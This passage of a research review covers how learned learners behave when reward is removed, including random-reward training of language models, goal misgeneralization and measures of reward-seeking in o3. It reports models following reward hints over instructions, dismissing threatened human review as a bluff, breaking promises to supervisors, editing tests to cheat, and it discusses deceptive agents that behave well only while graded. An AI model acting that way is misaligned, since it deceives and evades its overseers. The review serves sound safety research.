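Without the reward in the coding experiment, the context contains only the task and the model's own earlier programs. The model gets no error messages or other indication of whether those programs worked, yet, oddly, it does better than when it starts afresh. Kwon and colleagues think it imitates the earlier programs. Showing it ten of them raised the share of new programs that matched one from 16.3% to 34.3%, and telling it to try something different barely reduced the copying.

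Shuffling the lines of earlier programs or adding syntax errors lowered the score only slightly, while replacing the programs with ones for other tasks roughly halved it. Past attempts seem to help as rough examples of a solution. They add no information the model did not already have, which limits how much it can improve this way.

The models responded to rewards in the expected direction. With no rewards shown, they reproduced the best earlier program in 1.8% of new attempts and the worst in 3.1%. With true rewards shown, the rates were 3.0% and 2.5%. Kwon and colleagues call the effect small because the largest shift that rewards caused in their probability measure was about 14% of the shift caused by simply showing the worst program. For the best program, however, showing it without a reward raised the copying rate by 0.7 points, and adding the reward raised it by another 1.2.

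### Why the two studies disagree

The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A competent model can often tell what a working program looks like, so a reward adds little, but the reward matters a great deal when the task depends on the wording of an abstract the model has never seen. The models also differed, with Song and colleagues relying mainly on GPT-4.1 and Kwon and colleagues using smaller or mid-range models. The wording of the rewards had some influence too. In ScienceWorld, flipped rewards did more harm when Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with words such as "failure" and "success".

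The table sets out which comparisons separate the explanations and who ran them.

| Comparison | What it tests | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts without memory | Benefit of trying again | Song and colleagues; Kwon and colleagues; Xiao and colleagues, using Search-R1 |
| Same records, with rewards changed or omitted | Use of the reward | Kwon and colleagues; Song and colleagues in part |
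| Records or reflections removed | Use of other feedback | Jiang and colleagues |
| Reflection after every attempt, with the outcome hidden | Adaptation without a verdict | Xiao and colleagues |

Kwon and colleagues did not test models that had been trained to learn from rewards in context, and they say such models may behave differently. Testing Lin and colleagues' trained agents under the same reward conditions that Kwon and colleagues used would more closely match Wang and colleagues' bandit test without a reward input. Mastermind would suit this test well, because an experimenter could hide the score and the feedback on each guess separately.

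## What happens if training continues with the reward switched off?

If an agent's weights keep updating without reward, it doesn't necessarily lose its ability to adapt, even though the reward that produced this ability no longer reinforces it. How long the ability lasts depends on what else drives the updates, such as an old estimate of future reward or a bonus for varied choices.

### The policy gradient without reward

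Most of the agents in the bandit experiments learned by following a *policy gradient*, an estimate of the change in weights that would raise expected reward fastest. Its usual form is

$$g=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid H_t)\,\big(G_t-b(H_t)\big)\right].$$

The first factor is the change in weights that would make the chosen action more likely. The return $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode. The program compares this return with the baseline $b(H_t)$, an estimate made from the history so far.

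If every reward is zero and there is no baseline, every term is zero and the agent is no different from one with frozen weights. If the return is some other constant, the updates cancel out only on average, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid H)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid H)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid H)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Suppose a single number sets the agent's preference for the left arm, and the agent currently picks left 90% of the time. With a constant return of 1, each left pull raises that number by 0.1 and each right pull lowers it by 0.9, both scaled by the learning rate. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, but no single update is zero, so the preference changes randomly over time. In a network, all the weights change this way. Few settings of the weights let an agent adapt well, so enough random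 changes would probably damage its ability to adapt.

Random rewards have a similar effect. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate the average effect of coin-toss rewards on an agent choosing between two options. Small updates tend to make the agent's choices more predictable if it picks one option with a probability between 0.176 and 0.824, and less predictable outside that range. A trained bandit player is usually close to certain after a few pulls, so random rewards should gradually make it less decisive.

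A constant reward per step can still change what the agent learns if the agent can affect how long the episode lasts. In a maze where the episode ends at the target, a reward of 1 per step would teach the agent to avoid the target, and a reward of −1 would teach it to finish as soon as possible. If falling into a pit also ended the episode, the −1 reward would teach the agent to fall into a pit whenever one was closer than the target. This problem doesn't arise in the bandit games, which always last 100 pulls.

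### What an old critic does

In the program that Wang and colleagues used, the baseline comes from a critic, which keeps predicting reward after the experimenter switches the reward off. Early in a bandit game, it might predict 60 more wins. The return is now zero, so whichever action the agent takes gets a score of −60. The updates still average to zero, because the critic makes its estimate before the agent acts, but they are far noisier than in ordinary training, where the estimate is usually wrong by only a few wins. The noise shrinks as the critic's predictions fall toward zero.

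Training the critic can also disturb the agent's memory. The policy and the critic share one recurrent network in this design, so correcting the critic's estimates changes weights that the policy uses.

The critic matters more in programs that use *bootstrapping*. These don't wait for the end of the episode, and use the critic's estimate for the next step in place of the rest of the return. An action's score is then $r_t+\gamma V(H_{t+1})-V(H_t)$, where $V$ is the critic's estimate. With the reward at zero, this leaves

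$$\gamma V(H_{t+1})-V(H_t),$$

so the remembered value stands in for the reward.

In a corridor where reaching the end used to earn 1, with a discount factor of 0.9, a well-trained critic assigns a value of 1 to the last square before the end, and 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 to the squares behind it. From the square worth 0.81, a step forward scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 and a step back scores about −0.15, so the updates still favour going forward. From the last square, stepping to the end scores −1 because the episode finishes without a reward, while stepping back scores only −0.19. For a while, the updates therefore train the agent to approach the end and stop short of it. The critic also lowers its estimate for the last square, then for the squares behind it, until it has unlearned all of these values.

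An old critic gives no such guidance in the bandit with linked arms. Pulling either arm is equally informative there, so both lead on average to equally promising histories, and the immediate reward that made one arm better is gone.

Wang and colleagues processed each 100-pull bandit game in a single stretch, so their critic probably acted only as a baseline. Their visual task split episodes of up to 3,600 steps into 100-step stretches, and an outdated critic could have misled the agent there.

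### Entropy bonuses and weight decay

Many training programs add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the agent's choices are, to stop it from settling too early. For a single choice between two arms, the program then maximises

$$p\,\Delta+\beta\,S(p),\qquad S(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing the better arm, $\Delta$ is its advantage in expected reward, and $\beta$ is the size of the bonus. The maximum is at odds of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ to 1. With an advantage of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.05, which is the value that Wang and colleagues used in their two-stage task, the agent should pick the better arm at odds of about 22,000 to 1. Once the reward is gone, $\Delta$ is zero and the best odds are 1 to 1. A smaller bonus only delays this.

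The agent would then choose at random after every history, although its memory might still contain an accurate count of wins and losses. The bonus acts on the choices, and the program can make them equally likely by changing only the last layer of the network.

*Weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, is a greater threat to the memory itself. Suppose a unit keeps a running total by feeding 99% of its value back to itself at each step. After 50 steps, it retains 61% of its starting value. If decay lowers the 99% to 90%, it retains 0.5%. Ordinary training would restore the weight because forgetting reduces reward, but without reward, nothing counteracts the decay.

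### Language models trained on random rewards

The nearest experiments train language models on maths problems with random rewards. Normally a program checks each answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, the model answers each question several times, and the program scores each answer against the rest of its group:

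$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the group causes no update. A constant reward therefore has no effect here, although it makes the weights wander under the plain policy gradient without a baseline. Coin-toss rewards differ within almost every group of 16, so the updates continue.

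In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 49.4% by 29.1 percentage points with true rewards and by 21.4 with coin-toss rewards. Rewarding only one answer in a thousand, at random, eventually worked too. Normalisation gives a lone reward in a group of 16 answers a score of 3.9, which helps to explain how so few rewards could matter. When the reward was always zero, the model did not change. The gains from random rewards mostly did not appear in Llama and OLMo models.

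Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to a behavior the Qwen model already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without further training. This supports an objection from Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who argue that training should at least beat the improvement from a better prompt alone.

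Researchers disagree about why a random reward would strengthen a habit. GRPO uses *clipping* to limit how far a round of updates can raise a word's probability, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A word with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Shao and colleagues argue in a 2026 revision of their paper that clipping amplifies whatever the model already tends to do, and that the gains do not reflect a real improvement in ability.

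Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attribute the effect to the algorithm. With random rewards, two methods that follow the true policy gradient left the Qwen model's accuracy flat. GRPO and PPO, a related method with clipping, changed it considerably, and GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another. They also tested a two-armed bandit with equally good arms. Under GRPO, the agent drifted towards the arm it had favoured at the start, which did not happen under a plain policy gradient. Wang and colleagues trained their agents without clipping or group scores, so random rewards should make the agents' behaviour drift in no consistent direction rather than strengthen their existing habits.

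Chen and colleagues dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs with the Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than the runs, because under random rewards the larger part has a random sign and partly cancels over hundreds of updates, while even a small bias in one direction adds up.

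Their own explanation is that strong models lose less when rewards are random. If $n$ of $G$ answers are right, random rewards lower the total score of the right answers by an average of $n(G-n)/G$, which is 4 when 8 of 16 are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But this loss is exactly the score the right answers would have gained from true rewards, so the formula may explain why strong models suffer less damage, but not why they improve.

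The Qwen model may also have seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the model could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training and again found that random rewards helped the Qwen model but did little for Llama or made it worse. On problems that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

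In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems and concluded that memorised answers cannot be the whole explanation. They took two saved copies of an OLMo model, one from the end of its main training on text and one from slightly later, after training on more selective data. They then trained both copies on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination.

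| Source of the answers | Copy trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from the same data, so what a model has already learned affects what random updates do to it. The best runs are less impressive than they look, because picking one run out of 16 by its test accuracy uses information about right answers that the random reward left out. The best run reached 80%, but the average gain was 4.5 points, which means that most runs gained little or got worse.

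These experiments are relevant to meta-trained agents because they show that a learned ability can persist through hundreds of updates with uninformative rewards, and that the algorithm and starting weights affect the outcome. But none of them measured whether a model still improved within an episode.

### Adaptation that fades under an unchanged objective

In-context adaptation can also fade while training continues as before. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled examples followed by a new character, and at least one example always belonged to the new character's class. The model could copy the label from its context, or it could memorise the labels, which stayed the same throughout training. To find out which it was doing, Singh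 and colleagues tested it with reassigned labels, which it could get right only by using the context.

Singh and colleagues found that the ability to use the context appeared, peaked and then faded, while performance on the training task kept improving. They ran most of their experiments for 50 million updates. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before the peak.

A moderate penalty on large weights (weight decay) prevented the fading, at least for as long as training ran. The model still had a task to perform, and the penalty apparently favoured copying over memorising labels, which needs larger weights. With no task, the penalty would shrink the weights for both, so weight decay could still erode adaptation.

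Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined a two-layer version of the model in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. The model switched to a hybrid strategy, in which it recalled the right label from its weights but could give it only if that label appeared in the context. Nearly all of the switch came from changes in the first layer, while the second hardly changed. Most of the mechanism for adapting can therefore remain after the model stops adapting. The ability to adapt persisted when the context included the exact image the model had to label.

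Both papers study supervised learning with the training objective in place throughout. The ability faded because another solution suited that objective better. Ordinary meta-training rules out that solution by changing the task every episode, so a memorised answer is usually wrong.

Fine-tuning an agent on one task makes it memorise the answer again. If the left arm is always the better one, an agent that always pulls left does at least as well as one that counts wins and losses. After an unlucky run of losses on the left, the counting agent switches to the right and earns less reward, so training would teach it to ignore its history. Training on a single task with the true reward could therefore destroy adaptation faster than training with no reward.

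The available experiments don't test this directly. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) continued to update RL² agents on tasks outside their training range, such as making a simulated cheetah run in a new direction. The agents generally learned the new tasks well, but the reported scores don't measure whether they kept their old ability to adapt. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a meta-trained language model on a set of reading questions made it worse at its original meta-learning task. Training on both at once reduced performance on the original task about as much, which suggests a conflict between the tasks more than simple forgetting. That model also adapted through weight updates, so the result may not apply to agents that adapt through memory.

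### A direct test

No published experiment appears to continue training a meta-trained agent with zero reward and then measure how well it adapts. The independent-arm bandit would be a good task for this experiment, because training takes little compute and the regret from random play is known.

1. Train an agent with true rewards until its regret stops falling, and save it.
2. Make several copies and continue training each under a different condition. The machines keep paying and the agents keep seeing the results, so that only the training reward changes.
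3. At regular intervals, freeze each copy, reset its memory and measure its regret on 300 new machines with true rewards visible. These games play no part in training.

| Condition | Expected regret as updates accumulate |
|---|---|
| Weights frozen | No change |
| True reward | No change, or a slight fall |
| Zero reward, with entropy bonus | Rises to the level of random play |
| Zero reward, no entropy bonus | May rise while the critic adjusts, then levels off |
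| Random reward, no entropy bonus | Rises unevenly, with large differences between runs |

The agents should train without weight decay at first, with a separate comparison to measure its effect. The original agent should train with a small, fixed entropy bonus. Wang and colleagues reduced theirs to zero by the end of bandit training, and doing the same here would make the two zero-reward conditions identical. The random-reward condition needs dozens of runs because results varied so much between runs in the language-model experiments.

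An agent that ignores its results has an average regret of about 17 per game. Comparing regret on early and late pulls shows whether an agent adapts, because only an agent that adapts will do better on the late ones. If a copy stops adapting, the experimenter could investigate what it has lost by retraining only its last layer with true rewards and doing the same to a network with random weights. If the copy gets much closer to its old performance than the random network does, its memory still held useful information about the arms, and training without the reward had mainly damaged the link between that information and its choices.

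## Does the agent pursue the reward it sees or a goal fixed in training?

How well an agent adapts after its reward is removed doesn't show what goal it is pursuing. Suppose an agent trains in mazes, where it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a red door. The door is in a new place in every episode, usually at the end of the longest corridor, and the reward also appears in the agent's input. Training could produce an agent that looks for red doors, one that looks for anything that turns the reward input to 1, or one that looks for long corridors. Any of them would explore a new maze, remember the dead ends and go straight to the door on its second attempt, even with frozen weights. A test can only distinguish them if it puts the red door, the reward and the longest corridor in different places.

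An agent can also keep learning while it pursues a faulty copy of its goal. In *Value Internalization* (2024), an agent learns to predict the rewards a caregiver gives it, then trains without the caregiver, using its own predictions as the reward. When the researchers trained the predictor on only a twelfth of the data, the agent still learned to earn the predicted reward but reached the caregiver's goal less often. In one example, it moved in loops and never reached the target.

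### The reward side-channel experiment

Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed a way to test whether an agent holds its goal in its weights or reads it from its surroundings. In the discussion below the post, he calls the first internalisation and the second modelling. An agent that looks for red doors has an *internalised goal*. An agent that looks for whatever turns the reward input to 1 has an *observed goal*, because training taught it to read its goal from that input without fixing what the goal is.

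Hubinger further divides modelling into two kinds, which he calls corrigible and deceptive. A corrigible agent adopts the goal it observes as its own. A deceptive agent has some other goal and pursues the observed one only to survive training.

His experiment has three steps:

1. Train an agent that receives the reward from its previous step as part of its observation. Its network should have a memory, so that it can keep track of reward over several steps.
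2. At test, alter the observed reward so that it no longer matches the original.
3. Measure how well the agent scores on the old reward and on the new one.

He suggests comparing this agent with one that never receives its reward and one that receives the reward for each available action in advance. The table shows what each possible result would mean.

| Score on old reward | Score on new reward | Interpretation |
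|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Internalised goal |
| Low | High | Observed goal |
| Low | Low | Consistent with an internalised goal, according to Hubinger |
| High | High | Not among his predictions; the two rewards may not conflict enough |

Failure on both rewards is the hardest result to interpret, because a reward that contradicts the rest of the scene is unlike anything in training and could confuse an agent with either kind of goal. Adding noise to the observed reward, one of Hubinger's suggested extensions, would help. If harmless noise also ruins the agent's performance, the altered reward has probably damaged its abilities, and the test is weak evidence about its goal.

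It is unclear whether anyone has run the experiment in this form. Wang and colleagues came close with their simulated dopamine experiment. They falsified the signal that a network with frozen weights received, and its preferences followed the false signal. But a bandit offers no other clue to the better arm, so the network could not have shown an internalised goal even if it had one. A test would need a task like the maze, where the agent can recognise its old goal by sight.

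### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Researchers have done more work on a related problem, in which two possible goals coincide throughout training but differ at test. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they placed it randomly at test, the agent could still get past the obstacles, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. All other rewards in the game are zero, so the agent gets no penalty for running past the coin.

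Placing the coin at random in some training levels made the mistake less likely. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent can also learn the intended goal after training, by continuing to learn in the test levels without any reward information. This suggests that updates without reward can change which goal an agent pursues.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that makes this kind of mistake even though it can see its reward. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. In training, an expert partner visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to do well by following it. At test, the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always used a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and collected more and more negative reward. Its observations included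 its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following and explore.

The agent was still competent. It got around obstacles and kept up with its partner. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The competent agent earned less reward, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 on this task.

This result shows that an agent with a reward input does not necessarily pursue the reward it sees. It differs from Hubinger's experiment in that the observed reward was true and the misleading information came from the partner. It also doesn't rule out that the agent could have learned to heed its reward, since an agent trained with a reliable partner has little reason to learn what to do when the partner is wrong.

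Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well without further tuning, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. One of their cases uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with frozen weights and no reward. They gave it ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It had adapted to the examples in its context, but the rule it learned was to always ask a question first.

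Another of their agents trained on 25-step episodes in a grid where it collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Monsters were nearly always present during training. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered this situation in training, and they switched to apples.

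Reward can correct such a mistake if the agent continues to train on it. In a third environment, an agent rewarded for chopping trees first cut down nearly all of them, then earned almost no reward for a long time, and eventually learned to leave enough standing for the forest to regrow. If the reward had been removed when the forest collapsed, it could not have corrected the agent's behavior.

### How training tasks fix a goal

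Whether an agent adapts to a surprising reward should depend partly on how often its training tasks gave it reason to. The example below, with red and blue doors, shows this for an ideal learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Suppose that only one door gives rewards in each training episode, and that it is the red door in 99% of episodes and the blue door in the rest. The rewarding door gives a reward on nine visits out of ten. An unrewarded visit to the red door is then ten times as likely if blue is the rewarding door. The odds that red is the rewarding door start at 99 to 1, fall to 9.9 to 1 after one unrewarded visit, and are just under even after two. The agent should then try the blue door.

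If the reward had been behind the red door in every training episode, the learner would start out certain that it was there, and no number of unrewarded visits would make it switch. An experimenter who moved the reward to the blue door would conclude that the learner had an internalised goal. If the reward had been behind each door equally often in training, one unrewarded visit would be enough to make the learner switch, and it would appear to have an observed goal. The same way of learning can therefore produce either result in the side-channel experiment.

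A trained network need not match this ideal, but the example suggests a better experiment. An experimenter could train several agents, varying only how often the red door gives no reward, much as Langosco and colleagues varied the placement of the coin, and then move the reward at test. If agents still go to the red door after it often gave no reward in training, that would be stronger evidence of a goal fixed in the weights.

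### Turner's argument when reward is an input

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a general reason to doubt that agents pursue reward. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reward affects an agent by changing its weights, which makes the actions that led to reward more likely.
2. Each update strengthens whatever computation produced those actions. In a robot that earns reward for picking up litter, this may be a computation that detects litter and moves towards it.
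3. Such a computation doesn't have to refer to reward, so an agent can earn plenty of reward without representing it.
4. Training with reward therefore doesn't, by itself, make reward the agent's goal.

Carlsmith (2023) endorses this conclusion in *Scheming AIs*. The conclusion is weaker than Turner's claim that such agents will not come to value reward primarily for its own sake.

Making reward an input doesn't affect the first step, but the computation in the second step may now include reading the reward. The third step fails for bandit players, which must track their recent rewards to do well. Gwern's reply to Turner, that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, is strongest here because the inner learner behaves like one of those algorithms.

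Even so, an agent can use reward merely as evidence of where the payouts are, as the counting rule for two linked arms does. In ordinary bandits, such an agent behaves the same way as one that pursues the reward number itself.

A faulty machine could distinguish an agent that seeks reward from one that wants payouts only if the agent saw the payouts separately from its reward input, perhaps as coins in a tray, both in training and at test. Suppose the machine's third arm always puts a 1 into the agent's reward input but pays nothing. A network trained on working three-armed machines would probably settle on that arm. If it couldn't see the payouts, it would do this even if it wanted them, because it would have no way to detect the fault. If it could see the coins, choosing the faulty arm would mean that it preferred the number in its reward input to the coins.

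An agent that does pursue the reward it sees may have a reason to interfere with the process that produces it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse when this happens. They distinguish tampering with the function that computes reward from tampering with its inputs, and describe design principles that together remove the incentive for both.

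### Reward hints in a language model's prompt

A language model in ordinary use has no reward input, so experimenters must tell it about reward some other way. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, including versions from early and late in a capabilities-focused stage of reinforcement learning. The prompt gave the model an instruction and a conflicting hint that an odd number would earn reward. The late version followed the hint more often than the early version or the released o3, regardless of how the instruction was worded.

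The model responded to what the hint meant. It did not follow the hint when the experimenters renamed the reward field as something negative, such as a cost or a loss. As training went on, it increasingly followed hints about a "score" or a "grade". The late version even decoded a hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read. It sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

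In these tests the instruction stands in for the old goal and the hint for the altered reward, so the late version behaved more like an agent that pursues the reward it sees. But such an obvious conflict makes the prompt look like a test, and a model may respond to what it thinks the tester wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran five other prompt-based tests on early and late versions of o3. The late version sought reward more in two of them, the early version in two, and they tied in the fifth.

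### The grader gap

Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed the model's beliefs about reward without mentioning those beliefs in the test prompt. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles, style guides and other documents. The documents described what the grader and another party preferred, but never how AI models behaved, so the models couldn't just imitate an example. The preferences were mostly about harmless programming style, such as whether to build a list with an explicit loop or with a list comprehension, a more compact expression.

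A single belief about the grader was hard to interpret. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favored comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, so it wrote comprehensions to please them. A model that learns only what the grader likes might similarly assume that users like it.

The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite accounts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. For a feature $f$, such as comprehensions, the *grader gap* is

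$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

Here $R$ is the share of a copy's programs that have the feature, $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other party, and the subscripts show which option each prefers. If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

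When averaging across features, the researchers use log-odds, $\ln(R/(1-R))$, instead of $R$. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 90% to 96% are both increases of about 1, so a feature that is already very common can still show an effect.

### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in four versions of o3 from different points in the capabilities stage, before any safety training. They compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They tested each of the six pairs with three style features in two directions, which required 36 fine-tuned copies of each version, and averaged the results over 14 programming tests.

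The grader's average advantage over each of the other three parties trended upward. The gaps between those three changed much less, which counts against the idea that late versions simply respond more to any belief about an authority. The rise was clear in short programming tasks but uncertain in other tasks. In one test that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown was 17%.

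One task tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and breaking it to finish the job. According to the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the job and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
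|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it trained on any documents. Its behaviour therefore changed because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A test where the model could falsify regulatory reports produced the same pattern, with a small difference for the early version and a large one for the late version.

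### Checks and weaknesses

To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models with known leanings. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy favoured the party it had been trained to please. But on three other tests, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's leaning towards the grader.

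They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. This training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b took to cheating more strongly than Kimi K2.5 did. The documents mentioned none of the tricks these models had learned, so a larger gap suggests a broader tendency to please the grader.

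The main weakness is that the o3 versions often mentioned the grader's preferences in their written reasoning but hardly ever mentioned the other parties'. Late versions generally mentioned the grader's preferences more than early ones did. In one example, the late version recalls that the grader likes single quotation marks but not that the leadership likes double ones. A model that recalls only one side's preference faces no conflict and may assume that everyone shares it, which is the problem the paired documents were meant to solve.

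Højmark and colleagues respond that all four versions did well on direct questions about both sides' preferences. The average gap also rose when they counted only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference. But that filter kept at most 1.1% of the early version's answers in each of the ten tests they added to their original four. It also didn't require the reasoning to mention both sides.

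The statistics also leave out variation between training runs. The researchers estimated the probability that the average gap grew at 1.000 for each comparison with the grader, but this accounts only for chance variation in the answers. They fine-tuned each copy once and used it in all 14 tests, so an unusual training run would affect all 14. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the results stayed within 6 points of one another. But the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so fully independent runs might differ more.

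Fine-tuning may have changed more than the models' beliefs. The gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to cheat by editing test files did so in 2% of runs after training on the documents, no more than the original model. It still made an impossible test pass 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original. The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The method also took a lot of adjustment to work, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean that the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

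According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 describes related evidence from inside the network: signals that track how easily the model could exploit its environment, and reasoning about graders that does not appear in the model's written output. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

### What a reward-seeker does when nobody is grading

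Højmark and colleagues argue that when there is no grader, a reward-seeker's behaviour loses its connection to what the developers intended, because the approval it was pursuing is undefined. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that this could happen even if the grader had been perfect throughout training.

A simple model shows how much depends on what else the agent wants and how sure it is that nobody is grading. Suppose it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

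$$p\,R(a)+u(a),$$

where $p$ is its estimate of the chance that someone is grading, $R(a)$ is the reward the action would then earn, and $u(a)$ is the value it places on the action for any other reason. If it cares only about reward, $u$ is zero and the best action is the same for every $p$ above zero. Such an agent would go on acting as if someone were grading until it was certain that nobody was.

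Even a weak second preference can change this. Suppose a shortcut is worth 1 to the agent for other reasons, but the agent would lose 20 in reward if a grader saw it take the shortcut. The agent will take the shortcut if it thinks the chance of being graded is below 5%. It may also misjudge that chance. Højmark and colleagues note that current models sometimes misjudge whether a grader is present.

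The agent's behavior also depends on which part of the reward process it values. Carlsmith points out that agents that want reward within the current episode could behave very differently in new situations. One might try to manipulate sensor readings, another the people or models that evaluate it, and another the numbers stored in a database. During training, all could earn the same reward by doing the task well.

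Other agents may pursue reward only as a means, for example to stop developers from changing a different goal. Such an agent has no reason to keep pleasing graders once they can no longer affect what it cares about. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant argues that an agent with a hidden long-term goal would be foolish to reveal its misalignment by following an obvious reward hint. The late version of o3 did follow such hints, and the participant takes this as evidence that it just wanted the reward. The reply is that nothing in o3's training so far had discouraged open reward-seeking, so an agent with a hidden goal might have followed the hint too. The model's reasoning was also so long and convoluted that it supported almost any interpretation.

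A meta-trained agent could treat the loss of its observed reward as a sign that nobody is grading. If it has learned that reward accompanies grading, a blank reward input should lower its estimate of $p$, whereas an agent that never had reward in its input would get no such signal. If the first agent had other observations to learn from, it could keep adapting as skilfully as before, but towards the goal set by its second preference.

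## Can a learned learner sustain itself without any outside reward?

Published experiments don't appear to include a learned learner that sustains itself without any outside reward, although several systems do part of the job. To run indefinitely with no reward through either route, an agent would need:

- a measure of success that it computes for itself
- learning that lasts beyond the episode, when an ordinary meta-trained agent loses its memory
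- adaptation that doesn't decay when it runs for longer than its training episodes.

The bandit player that followed the lights had no measure of success, and in a short episode with reliable lights it didn't need one. Suppose that after years of play, someone rewires the machines so that the lights mark the worse arm nine times out of ten. The player would settle on the worse arm and earn close to 0.25 per pull instead of 0.75, and nothing it observes would reveal the problem. The Hebbian networks of Najarro and Risi have the same weakness, because their learning rules contain no term for how well the robot is walking.

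An agent can still learn from a signal it makes for itself. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) allows for learning from data that the agent generates itself.

### A learned reward function

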